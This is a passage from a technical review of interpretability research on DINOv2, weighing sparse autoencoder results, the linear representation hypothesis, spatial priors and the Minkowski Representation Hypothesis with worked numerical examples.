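The following controls would help to separate these causes:

| Possible cause | Control |
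|---|---|
| Atoms built from real activations | Train an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of atoms and the same sparsity |
| Uneven variance | Compare with random directions that have the same covariance as the activations |
| Squared error | Rescale the activations to equal variance in every direction before training |
| Non-negative codes | Allow negative coefficients, or merge opposite atoms |
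| Any combination of these | Train the same autoencoder on artificial activations built from near-orthogonal atoms |

The random and Grassmannian baselines do none of this. In the fuller version, Fel and colleagues treat random vectors as the dictionary's starting point and say that training made it more coherent. But an archetypal dictionary cannot start as random directions in all 768 dimensions, because its atoms must stay in or near the hull of the activations. So the comparison shows that the dictionary differs from random directions, but it doesn't show that training moved it away from them.

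Earlier experiments partly provide the first control. The ordinary TopK dictionary that Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained on DINOv2 had a coherence of 0.73, compared with about 0.18 for 2,000 random directions. The TopK dictionaries of Chiaburu and colleagues, also trained without the archetypal constraint, were even more coherent. High coherence therefore doesn't require building atoms from activations, although doing so increases it. However, coherence measures only the most similar pair of atoms in each dictionary, and uneven variance and squared error also affect ordinary autoencoders.

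### Orthogonality between levels

If the correlations are a property of the network, one could keep the linear hypothesis and relax near-orthogonality. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that concepts form a hierarchy in which directions are orthogonal between levels but not necessarily within one. The directions for "dog" and "cat" could then be similar, as long as both were nearly orthogonal to the direction for "animal". This would keep interference low where it matters most, between concepts that occur in the same patch, since "dog" occurs with "animal" but rarely with "cat". Three of the paper's five authors, Fel, Lubana and Ba, also worked on the DINOv2 dictionary.

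Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang described in 1993. An ordinary encoder computes all its scores at once, whereas matching pursuit chooses an atom, subtracts its contribution, and then scores the atoms again on the remainder, called the residual.

Suppose an activation (1.4, 0.3) contains the fur atom (1, 0) from the earlier example at strength 1 and the whiskers atom (0.8, 0.6) at strength 0.5. An encoder that uses the atoms themselves as weights scores fur at 1.4 and whiskers at 1.3. Its reconstruction, (2.44, 0.78), is much too large because it counts the shared part of the two atoms twice. Matching pursuit first selects fur at 1.4, which leaves (0, 0.3), and then scores whiskers at only 0.18. Its reconstruction, (1.54, 0.11), is much closer, but the code still has too much fur and too little whiskers. Learned encoder weights could also avoid the double counting.

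Costa and colleagues prove that, after each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen. They argue that this favours orthogonality between levels, because each new atom has to explain something the previous one left over. But the guarantee covers only the latest atom. In the example, the first residual is orthogonal to fur, but the second, (−0.14, 0.19), is not. The guarantee also holds for any data, even noise, so it is not evidence that a network organises its concepts in levels.

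To test whether the method finds a known hierarchy, Costa and colleagues built an artificial tree of concepts and set how similar the directions within each level were. They measured how far the learned correlations within a level differed from the true ones, and also measured spurious correlations between levels. This is a better test than coherence when related concepts have similar directions, because a dictionary that forced all its atoms apart would do badly on the first measure.

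A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trained several kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2, then varied the number of atoms allowed per activation. The ReLU-based autoencoders stopped improving as the limit rose because they could not use more atoms than they had activated during training. Matching pursuit can keep improving because each step removes part of the remaining error. The paper also tracks the Babel function, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and a group of others. When applied to the atoms chosen for an activation, it measures how much interference they could cause together, unlike the coherence of the whole dictionary.

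The matching-pursuit dictionaries of Chiaburu and colleagues fit this weaker version of the hypothesis, since they had high coherence and the best caption scores. This suggests that captions can explain atoms even when the dictionary as a whole isn't near-orthogonal. It doesn't show that the correlated atoms were on the same level of a hierarchy.

### One concept with two directions

Recent work on vision-language models also questions the linear hypothesis's usual assumption that each concept has one direction. These models place images and texts in a joint space, so a photograph of a baseball game and its caption should get similar vectors. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined four such models, including CLIP, in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. For each model, they trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors. They then looked for pairs of atoms, one from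 each autoencoder, that tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs.

Pairs of atoms with more strongly correlated activity had more similar directions, but even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 typically had quite different directions. In CLIP, the image and text atoms for baseball had a cosine of 0.58, and those for policemen had a cosine of 0.50.

Correlated directions matter for any dictionary that covers both images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues show that, for very sparse codes with enough atoms, reconstruction is best when each concept gets one atom for images and another for text. With too few atoms, the autoencoder merges directions that are close together, even when they stand for different concepts. If a concept's image and text directions have a cosine of 0.58 and are forced to share an atom, the best shared atom lies halfway between them and misses 21% of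 the squared strength of each.

Separate autoencoders avoid this problem but number their atoms differently, so Lee, Kwon and colleagues matched the atoms one to one after training, using correlations in their activity. When they searched for each image's caption with the resulting codes, the correct caption ranked first for 16.0% of images. The figure was 6.1% for a single autoencoder trained on both kinds of vector and 7.1% for the best method that aligned the codes during training. However, the best training-time method classified images slightly more accurately, at 26.6% against 25.1%.

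The cosines are weaker evidence than the search results, because two autoencoders can also learn different atoms from the same data. When Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared a rabbit concept across two random seeds, the cosine was 0.58, the same as for baseball. Measuring how much of the difference comes from images and text would require training two autoencoders on images alone and matching their atoms in the same way.

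Lee, Kwon and colleagues also point to the modality gap, the known tendency of image and text vectors to occupy separate regions of the joint space. If an image and its caption had the same code and every concept had the same direction in both modalities, their vectors would be identical, so the gap implies that some directions differ. But a constant offset between image and text vectors would also produce a gap, even if every concept had the same direction in both.

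DINOv2 is trained only on images, but its patch and register tokens could differ in a similar way. To test this, one could train a separate dictionary on each kind of token and match atoms that are active in the same images. Two dictionaries trained on patch tokens alone would serve as the baseline.

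## Features that are always active and patches that depend on their neighbours

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active atoms per token (eight for the large DINOv2 dictionary), but not how often each of the 32,000 atoms is active. Fel and colleagues plotted each atom as a point, with the number of tokens on which it is active on the horizontal axis and its average strength on those tokens, E(zᵢ | zᵢ > 0), on the vertical axis.

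When atoms are plotted by frequency and strength, most fall within a triangle, and the more frequent ones tend to be weaker. Equally frequent atoms can differ a lot in strength, so some contribute far more than others to the length of an activation. Three atoms fall outside the triangle because they are active across the whole dataset, though only weakly. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

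The definition of the linear representation hypothesis allows such atoms, but these three make up a large share of the few atoms active on a token. If each were active on half of all tokens, together they would account for an average of 1.5 of a token's eight active atoms, while three typical atoms together account for less than a thousandth of one. Superposition also relies on concepts being rare, and position is not rare because every patch has one.

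Left and right may have separate atoms for the same reason that white and black shirts do, which is that a non-negative code needs two opposite atoms to represent one signed quantity. The left and right atoms would each be active on about half of the patches. The lack of a "top" atom is consistent with this, since one atom can represent vertical position if its strength is zero at the top edge and grows towards the bottom.

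### Whether dense features are training artefacts

Autoencoders for language models also produce atoms that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and it was unclear whether these dense features came from the network or from the autoencoder's training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained an autoencoder, removed the subspace spanned by all atoms active on more than 10% of tokens from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

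The new autoencoder had far fewer dense atoms than the old one, though it should have had about as many if training always turned some atoms into dense ones. When Sun and colleagues instead deleted the subspace of an equal number of non-dense atoms, many dense atoms still appeared. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 atoms, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense atoms.

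The test shows that dense atoms come from particular directions in the activations. It is weaker evidence that these directions carry concepts, because the control matches the number of atoms but not the variance. The dense subspace probably held much more of the variance than the control, and some of the dense atoms lay almost entirely within the few directions of greatest variance. Deleting other directions with the same total variance would be a stricter control.

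Better evidence comes from what individual dense atoms do. Some vary with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break or the last full stop. One pair affects the model's confidence in its next-word predictions. Sun and colleagues found that removing the pair's direction changed the spread of those predictions much more than removing the directions of randomly chosen atoms. The effect shrank when they held the scaling in the final normalisation constant, so the direction seems to control the model's confidence through that scaling.

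Most atoms that were active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder weights and a nearly opposite direction. One would expect this if each pair represents a single signed quantity, as suggested above for left and right.

Another group of dense atoms is harder to fit into the linear hypothesis, because their meaning appears to change with the text. One pair of atoms separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along such a direction moved the model's continuation towards the atom's meaning in that passage. A language model then classified which atom of the pair the continuation matched. For the most steerable pairs, it could not classify 2–5% of cases when given examples from the same passage, and 53–80% when given examples from other passages. Elhage and colleagues required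 a feature to keep its meaning regardless of the values of other features, and these directions may not. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the atoms could instead stand for something general that is hard to describe.

Fel and colleagues cite this work but report no retraining test on DINOv2. The three position atoms are still unlikely to be artefacts, because simple classifiers can predict position from the activations without an autoencoder.

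### A sparse part and a small dense part

The smallest change to the linear hypothesis that would accommodate such features is to add a few directions that every token may use:

a = zD + uB + b

Here zD is the usual sparse sum of atoms and b is the learned offset. B holds a small number r of extra directions, and u holds their r coefficients, which can have either sign and can be nonzero for every token. Stacked with one row per token, the extra terms uB form a matrix UB whose rows all lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. Because r is small, UB is low-rank, which makes this a "sparse plus low-rank" model.

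Two directions would be enough to represent position, h for left to right and v for top to bottom. A patch of grass at the left edge, halfway down, could then have the activation 2 × grass − h + b. The position term is still present in every patch, but the dictionary no longer needs atoms to represent it.

The dense part need not interfere with the sparse part. A readout can ignore the two position directions completely, and removing them would take only about 0.26% of the squared length from an atom with a random direction in 768 dimensions. Concepts can therefore stay sparse and nearly orthogonal outside those two dimensions.

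Fel and colleagues remark that their statistics resemble such a mixture, but they do not fit one. A fit would mean little unless r stayed small, since 768 dense directions can reproduce any activation. A model that minimises squared error would also use its dense part for the directions with the most variance, so it might miss the position atoms, which are weak. To avoid this, one could fix the dense directions in advance with a position classifier, retrain the autoencoder, and check whether the three always-active atoms disappear and whether eight atoms per token then reconstruct more of the activation.

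### Atoms for the class token and for registers

Position within the image is one way in which tokens differ, and their type is another. To find atoms that specialise in certain tokens, Fel and colleagues averaged each atom's activity at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images. They call the resulting list of 261 averages the atom's footprint. Dividing the footprint by its total gives shares p₁ to p₂₆₁, and the entropy of the shares measures how widely the activity is spread:

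entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₆₁ ln p₂₆₁)

The entropy is 0 for an atom active on a single token position, 1.39 for one spread evenly over the four registers, and 5.56 for one spread evenly over all 261 positions.

Most atoms had high entropy, so they could appear almost anywhere. Those with low entropy fell into three groups. Some were active only in part of the image, such as the left side or the bottom. One atom was active on the class token of every image and nowhere else. Hundreds were active only on registers.

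The class-only atom seems to carry no information about the image. Fel and colleagues link it to the learned vector that marks the class token's position and compare it to an ID or passport. Such an atom is useful to the dictionary even if the network never uses it, because the autoencoder has one offset b for all tokens. If class tokens have a different average from patches, some atom has to supply the difference for every class token.

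The register-only atoms are more varied. Fel and colleagues looked at the images that activated them and found properties of the whole picture rather than of any object in it: lighting style, motion blur, patterns of light reflected through water or glass, artistic distortion, and lens effects. This agrees with Darcet and colleagues' earlier finding that large vision transformers without registers store image-wide information in a few patch tokens. However, the evidence is only a set of examples. A direct test would be to gradually blur or relight a photograph and see whether the corresponding atom responds in proportion.

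The hundreds of register atoms are not surprising, because registers make up four of every 261 tokens and the same share of 32,000 atoms is about 490. The class token's share would be about 120, so it is harder to explain why it has only one atom to itself. It may mostly use the same atoms as the patches, since object categories matter to both. Or the dictionary may describe the class token poorly. In the earlier DINOv2 dictionary by Fel, Lubana and colleagues, the class token had the largest reconstruction error of any token.

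All of this is consistent with the linear hypothesis, which allows an atom to be limited to one kind of token. However, patches make up 98% of the tokens, so averages over the dictionary can hide whatever is peculiar to the other five tokens.

### Position from layer to layer

To track positional information through the network without a dictionary, Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict a token's position from its activations, using a million ImageNet images. The classifiers were almost perfect in the early layers and could still recover a patch's exact row and column up to about layer 8 of 12, after which accuracy fell sharply. The class token and registers remained identifiable through the last layer.

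The classifier has a vector of 768 weights for each of the 256 patch positions, and the arrangement of these vectors shows how the network stores position. In early layers the vectors point in many different directions. They occupy fewer dimensions with depth, and in the last layers they lie close to a plane, on which the 16 × 16 grid forms a smooth sheet. Averaging all activations at each position, without the classifier, gave much the same result.

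Fel and colleagues compare this to two ways brains represent things. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus responds when the rat is at one particular spot. In axis coding, a cell's response rises steadily along one dimension, like a coordinate. DINOv2 appears to move from something like place cells to something like axis coding.

Position can therefore be sparse in one layer and dense in another. If each of the 256 grid positions has its own direction, each direction is needed for only one token per image, as the linear hypothesis predicts. If two coordinates replace those directions, both are needed for nearly every patch. The dictionary with the three always-active atoms describes the last layer, so it may be misleading about earlier ones.

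"Two dimensions" is also an approximation. Fel and colleagues name stable rank as their measure, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 10, 5, 5 and 5 give a stable rank of only 1.75, even though four dimensions are in use. The smooth sheet in their plots is therefore better evidence for a plane than the stable rank alone.

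Exact positions become hard to read, and the reason must be that the coordinates are too weak compared with everything else that varies along the same directions. The move to a plane doesn't explain the loss, because two precise coordinates would be enough to identify all 256 patches, just as a row and column number are. Coarse information about left, right and bottom survives, and the three atoms represent this information.

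### The shape of a single image

Fel and colleagues asked how the representations of patches from one image are arranged relative to each other. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often show the result as a picture in which each patch's values on the first three components set its red, green and blue levels.

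For DINOv2, these pictures show smooth regions of colour that follow the outlines of objects, although the network received no outlines in training. A few components account for much of the variation among the patches of an image. When Fel and colleagues applied one PCA to five photographs of snow leopards together, the leopards received similar colours in all five, so the arrangement is at least partly shared across images.

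Smooth colours could simply reflect position, since neighbouring patches have similar coordinates. However, position mostly appeared in intermediate components, around the third to the fifth, and not in the two strongest. When Fel and colleagues removed the position directions from the activations and repeated the analysis, the colours still changed smoothly and followed the object. The researchers show this for a single photograph of a rabbit and give no numerical measure of smoothness before and after the removal, so it is unclear how much of the structure depended on position.

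They interpret the remaining smoothness as a sign that tokens are mixtures of a few landmark points, and argue that PCA, being linear, could not have created curved or connected shapes by itself. They are right about PCA, but sparse sums of directions can produce similar pictures. Neighbouring patches usually show the same object, so they should share most of their atoms and get similar colours. If all the patches of an image use the same 20 atoms, their activations fill at most 20 dimensions, however many atoms the dictionary has. Smooth, low-dimensional activations are a problem only for a version of the linear hypothesis in which each patch's atoms are independent of the other patches' atoms.

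### A loss that ignores where patches are

The linear hypothesis describes one activation at a time, so its definition does not assume that patches are independent of each other. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, including Fel, argue that sparse autoencoders add this assumption without stating it.

For an image with 256 patches, the usual loss is a sum with one reconstruction error and one sparsity penalty for each patch:

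loss = Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − zᵢD‖² + λ Σᵢ penalty(zᵢ)

Shuffling an image's patch activations, with each code moving along with its activation, only reorders the terms in the loss's sums, so the loss doesn't change. The loss therefore doesn't favour an atom that covers a whole dog over one that covers scattered pieces of several objects, provided both reconstruct the activations equally well.

The same point can be made in terms of probability, as Lubana and colleagues had earlier done for the order of words in language models. If we treat the loss as a measure of how improbable a set of codes is, codes with a total penalty P have a prior probability proportional to e^(−P). Because P is a sum over patches, e^(−P) is a product with one factor per patch, so the patches are independent under this prior. BatchTopK links patches slightly because they share a budget of active atoms, but the link is no stronger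 between neighbours than between patches in different images.

Real activations depend on those of neighbouring patches. Mencattini and colleagues predicted DINOv2 activations from neighbouring patches and from an equal number of random patches in the same image, and the neighbours explained more of the variance. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones at every layer. Position probably explains part of this too, because neighbours have more similar coordinates than random patches. Mencattini and colleagues also observed that the average activations at each position still form a grid, which looks like the position sheet that Fel and colleagues found.

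Even with an independent prior, a smooth image will produce fairly smooth codes, because the encoder gives similar codes to similar activations. Leaving out the dependence between neighbouring patches matters most where several codes fit about equally well, because the loss then doesn't favour the one that agrees with the surrounding patches. Mencattini and colleagues say this causes a common defect in visual concept maps, in which an atom for grass is inactive on some patches of a lawn and unrelated atoms are active there instead.

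### A smooth code and a local code

The proposed remedy, the Markov-Field Linear Representation Hypothesis, keeps all three conditions of the linear hypothesis and adds an assumption about neighbouring patches. Each patch's code is the sum of two parts, z = s + r. The smooth code s should be similar in neighbouring patches, as it would be for sky, grass or the body of a dog. The local code r, or innovation, covers what the neighbours do not predict, such as a thin pole in front of a wall. The hypothesis is named after a type of statistical model in which each point depends directly only on its neighbours.

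Spatial-SAE is an autoencoder built on this assumption. For one image, with a row for each patch in A, S and R, its loss is

½‖A − (S + R)D‖² + λ_S‖S‖₁ + λ_R‖R‖₁ + (μ/2) × [Σ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ‖R‖² − Σ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²]

The first three terms are the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalties. The sums in the brackets run over pairs of neighbouring patches. Differences between neighbours raise the penalty on the smooth code and lower it on the local code. The term κ‖R‖² stops the local code from growing without limit to reduce its penalty, and κ is the smallest constant that keeps the local code's total penalty from going below zero. When μ = 0, the position of the patches no longer matters.

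Four patches in a row and a single atom show how this works. The table gives the value of each part of the brackets, with κ = 3.41 for this arrangement:

| Activity of the atom on the four patches | Cost in the smooth code | Cost in the local code |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 3.8 |

An atom that covers the whole row incurs no penalty in the smooth code, and one that appears on a single patch incurs a smaller penalty in the local code. A pattern with holes incurs a large penalty in both, so training now discourages it.

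On real activations, nobody knows in advance which part of a code is smooth. Spatial-SAE estimates a patch's smooth code from its 12 nearest neighbours, using an attention step that excludes the patch itself. It subtracts the reconstruction from the patch's activation, and a separate encoder represents the remainder with the local code. The two codes use separate parts of the dictionary. In the TopK version for DINOv2, the smooth code has 2,688 atoms, with 14 active per patch, and the local code has 384, with 2 active per patch.

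### What the spatial assumption gains

Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known concepts. They placed 256 concepts on a 16 × 16 grid of patches, some as broad, smooth regions and others as small local spots, and turned them into 32-dimensional activations. They tested 60 settings of region size and smoothness with five random seeds each, for 300 comparisons per type of autoencoder.

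Spatial-SAE reportedly recovered the true concepts better in 288 of the 300 settings (96%). This matches its average win rate against four types of autoencoder on a score called MCC: 100% against TopK and BatchTopK, 98.7% against JumpReLU and 85.7% against ReLU.

The comparison was uneven, however, because in these runs Spatial-SAE received the true smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the ordinary autoencoder received only their sum. In a further experiment with TopK, an autoencoder that received the two parts but had no spatial penalty beat the ordinary one in 99% of settings. Adding a weak spatial penalty improved the score again in 96% of settings, and a penalty ten times as strong did so in 64%. The spatial assumption therefore helps on data of this kind if the penalty has the right strength, but the figure of 288 mostly reflects the extra information that Spatial-SAE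 received.

For DINOv2, Spatial-SAE had to separate the two parts itself. The activations came from the patches of ADE20K, whose images have a category label for every pixel. For each category, Mencattini and colleagues found the atom whose active patches best matched the labelled region. They measured the match with an F1 score and divided it by the score of a linear probe, so 100 would mean that a single atom does as well as the probe. The dictionaries had 3,072 atoms, about 16 of them active per patch:

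| Autoencoder | Concept match, ordinary | Concept match, spatial | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2% | 41.4% |

The codes also followed the labelled regions more closely. One score measures how much more alike codes are within a region than between regions at the same distance. For TopK, it rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model that can also read images, rated the spatial atoms as more consistent in meaning and better at covering the object. It wasn't told which method each atom came from.

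The region score is not reliable by itself, because codes can be very smooth without matching anything in the image. When Mencattini and colleagues made the spatial penalty a hundred times stronger than their final choice, the region score rose sharply while the concept match collapsed.

### The price in reconstruction

With TopK, the spatial autoencoder leaves 48% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30% for the ordinary one. Mencattini and colleagues expected it to reconstruct less accurately, because the dictionary that reconstructs best with a fixed number of atoms may have atoms that mix several concepts. The gap was largest for detail that changes quickly from patch to patch, where they say concepts are not found. The ordinary autoencoder's lead in variance explained grew from 0.11 for the broadest patterns to 0.37 for the finest.

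How well an atom matches a concept depends on what counts as a concept. The labels in ADE20K mostly mark whole objects and surfaces, so an atom scores well if it fills a region. But the 50 atoms that Fel and colleagues found most important for segmentation were all active in narrow bands along the edges of objects. An edge atom would score badly against these labels even if it had a clear meaning, and the spatial version reconstructs such fine patterns least well.

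The gain also shrinks if we compare autoencoders that reconstruct equally well instead of those with equally many active atoms. Mencattini and colleagues publish results for several numbers of active atoms, which allow this comparison for TopK:

| Autoencoder | Active atoms per patch | Variance explained | Concept match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 |
| Spatial | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
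| Ordinary | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 |
| Spatial | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

Spatial-SAE needs 64 active atoms to match an ordinary autoencoder with eight, and its lead in concept match then falls to three points, close to the variation between training runs. It needs 256 to come near an ordinary autoencoder with 16, and by then it has no lead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Spatial-SAE, because Mencattini and colleagues chose its settings for 16 active atoms. Still, sparsity is one of the conditions of the linear hypothesis, and 256 active atoms out of 3,072 is no longer very sparse.

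Spatial-SAE assumes the linear hypothesis and does not test it. Its definition includes sparsity and near-orthogonality, and the DINOv2 scores measure where atoms are active, not the angles between them. It does provide a way to explain smooth images and patchy concept maps without giving up directions, so the case for replacing directions with mixtures of archetypes needs evidence beyond smoothness.

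## Tokens as sums of convex mixtures

Fel and colleagues think the smooth, low-dimensional arrangement of an image's patches suggests a geometry based on landmarks instead of directions. A patch of fur might lie near rabbit among animals, near brown among colours and near fluffy among textures, and its activation would be the sum of these three positions. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis (MRH), after the Minkowski sum, which combines sets by adding one point from each in every possible way. They present it as a working hypothesis with preliminary support.

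### Archetypes and conceptual spaces

The landmarks come from archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994. It describes data points x₁ to xₙ with a few archetypes a₁ to a_k, under two constraints:

- Each archetype is a convex combination of data points: aⱼ = bⱼ₁x₁ + … + bⱼₙxₙ.
- Each data point is approximately a convex combination of archetypes: xᵢ ≈ zᵢ₁a₁ + … + zᵢₖaₖ.

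The first constraint keeps the archetypes inside the convex hull of the data, and the second keeps every reconstruction inside the convex hull of the archetypes. Reconstructing as many points as possible therefore pushes the archetypes to the edge of the data. If the data fill a disc, three archetypes form a triangle with its corners on the rim, covering 41% of the disc. The best approximation of a point outside the triangle is the nearest point on its boundary. K-means, by contrast, would place three centres well inside the disc.

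The archetypal autoencoder used to learn the DINOv2 dictionary applies only the first constraint. Its codes can have non-negative entries of any size, so a reconstruction can lie outside the convex hull. Its good fit is therefore not evidence that tokens are convex mixtures, even though the autoencoder is called archetypal.

Fel and colleagues also draw on Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, weight and temperature. A concept is a convex region in such a space, so if two objects fall under a concept, everything on the straight line between them does too. Fel and colleagues compare the prototypes, or focal points, of each region to archetypes.

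Convex regions appear in both this picture and the linear one. A linear probe for "rabbit" accepts every activation whose score exceeds a threshold, and these activations form a half-space, which is convex. The half-space is unbounded, so an activation's score can increase without limit, whereas a region between landmarks is bounded. Archetypes are also only loosely comparable to prototypes, because an archetype is always an extreme case, while a typical rabbit may lie in the middle of the rabbit region.

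### What the prototypes in DINOv2's training do

Fel and colleagues see further support in how DINOv2 was trained. Oquab and colleagues trained it with two small networks, called heads (unrelated to attention heads), on top of the transformer. The DINO head takes the class token as input, and the iBOT head takes the patch tokens. According to Fel and colleagues, each head reduces a token to 256 numbers and scores it against 128,000 learned vectors, called prototypes. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. They conclude that this training favours tokens that are weighted combinations of landmarks from several prototype sets.

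The weights have the right form for a convex combination, but training never uses them to build one. The loss only compares the student's weights with the teacher's:

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the head outputs (0.8, 0.6). The scores are then 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing them by 0.1 before the softmax, as such heads do to sharpen the result, gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Averaging the prototypes with these weights gives (0.88, 0.12), not the original output of (0.8, 0.6).

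*On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2024) interprets such weights as the probabilities that an image belongs to each of many clusters. Under this interpretation, a weight of 0.88 means that the image has an 88% chance of belonging to a cluster, not that it is 88% made of that cluster's prototype.

The prototypes lie in the head's 256-dimensional output space. The map from activations to that space is nonlinear, so a convex mixture in the output space need not correspond to one in activation space. Each kind of token is also compared with only one set of prototypes, so the training objective does not require any patch to combine two sets.

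There may also be far fewer than 128,000 distinct prototypes. Govindarajan and colleagues counted two prototypes as the same if their cosine was above 0.975. They found only 939 distinct prototypes out of 65,536 in a base-size transformer trained with a variant of DINO, and 875 out of 8,192 in one trained with iBOT. Their published counts do not include DINOv2. Training encourages the network to use all prototypes about equally often, which it can do by duplicating the most used ones. The term in DINOv2's objective that spreads out activations does not prevent this, because it does not act on the prototypes.

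A comparison between training methods would be more informative. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) trains a version of DINOv2 without heads, prototypes or the softmax over them, using distances between normalised activations instead. If its tokens resembled convex mixtures as much as DINOv2's do, the prototypes could not be the cause of the resemblance.

### The definition

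The MRH starts with a list of archetypes a₁ to a_c, with far more archetypes than dimensions. It divides them into m separate groups, called tiles. The convex hull of the archetypes in tile i is a polytope Pᵢ, which is a shape with flat sides and corners, such as a segment, a triangle or a cube. If X is the set of a layer's activations, the hypothesis requires:

- Minkowski sum: X = P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Pₘ, where ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum.
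- Block-convex codes: each activation is a sum of convex combinations, one from each of a few active tiles. If S is the set of active tiles, its size is far below m.
- Block structure: in the table ZᵀZ, which records how strongly archetypes are active together, the blocks match the tiles.

The third condition appears in the definition in the conference version but not in the fuller one.

For a token that shows a rabbit, Fel and colleagues suggest one tile for animal category, one for position and one for depth. With invented weights, the activation might be

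(0.8 rabbit + 0.2 squirrel) + (0.7 left + 0.3 centre) + (0.9 foreground + 0.1 background).

The weights add up to one within each tile, and so to three overall. If the weight of rabbit rises, the total weight of the other animals must fall. Under the linear hypothesis, the coefficients for rabbit and squirrel can rise together without limit.

The block structure does not follow from the other two conditions. Suppose two tiles have two archetypes each and both tiles are active on every token. Each weight is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the weights in one tile are independent of those in the other. The average product of two weights is 1/6 within a tile, because they sum to 1, but 1/4 between tiles. Archetypes from different tiles would then be more active together than archetypes from the same tile. To get the expected blocks, different tiles have to be active on different tokens,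 which is unlikely for position and depth because every patch has both.

The first condition also requires the average of any two possible activations to be a possible activation, because a sum of convex sets is convex. Conversely, any single polytope satisfies the condition with just one tile, whose archetypes are the polytope's corners. Dividing it into several tiles is worthwhile only if this gives a shorter or more meaningful description.

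Several tiles can represent the same region with far fewer archetypes than a single tile. For example, twelve tiles with two archetypes each, all in independent directions, sum to a 12-dimensional box with 4,096 corners. The twelve tiles have 24 archetypes in total, while a single tile would need one for each corner.

In *Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) construct 12 attention heads with two key–value pairs each and prove that a single head needs 4,096 pairs to compute exactly the same sum. The outputs are single numbers, so their hull is a line segment with only two endpoints. The hull shows which outputs are possible, but not how complicated a rule is needed to produce them.

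### Why attention adds convex mixtures

The theoretical case for the MRH is a short derivation about attention, which has three steps.

First, a single head's output, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, is a weighted average of its values and so lies in their convex hull.

Second, a linear map followed by the addition of a fixed vector, together called an affine map, leaves the weights unchanged:

W(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …) + b = α₁(Wv₁ + b) + α₂(Wv₂ + b) + …

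The fixed vector b can move inside the sum because the weights add up to one. A head's output matrix therefore moves the archetypes but doesn't change a point's weights on them.

Third, the layer adds the projected outputs of its heads. Each output lies in the convex hull of that head's projected values, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls. In DINOv2-B, the sum has 12 hulls with 261 projected values each, or 3,132 archetypes for one image at one layer.

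Two heads in two dimensions are enough to show this (the values here are already projected):

| Head | Values | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Second | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 0.25, 0.75 | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Sum | | | (1.35, 1.15) |

The first head's hull is a triangle and the second's is a segment. Their Minkowski sum is a pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 2). The point (1.35, 1.15) lies inside the pentagon but outside both the triangle and the segment, so neither head could have produced it alone.

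Fel and colleagues also show that if a head attends to only some of the tokens, its output lies in the smaller hull of those tokens' values, and that if one token's score is far above the rest, the output moves towards that token's value. That value is a corner of the hull if no mixture of the other values can reproduce it. With 261 tokens, a token that scores 5 points above every other gets only 36% of the weight, while a lead of 10 gives it 99%.

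Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, also use Minkowski sums to describe multi-head attention. They study the limit in which each head attends only to its highest-scoring token, and use the sums to count how many combinations of top-scoring tokens the heads can produce as the query changes. Their polytopes describe how attention divides the space of queries, so they do not show where activations lie.

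### How much of the hull a head can reach

The derivation shows that attention outputs lie inside a Minkowski sum, but the MRH requires the activations to fill it. Fel and colleagues therefore assume that each head can produce every possible set of positive weights. Even then, the outputs would fill only the interior of the hull, because a softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, though they could come arbitrarily close to the boundary.

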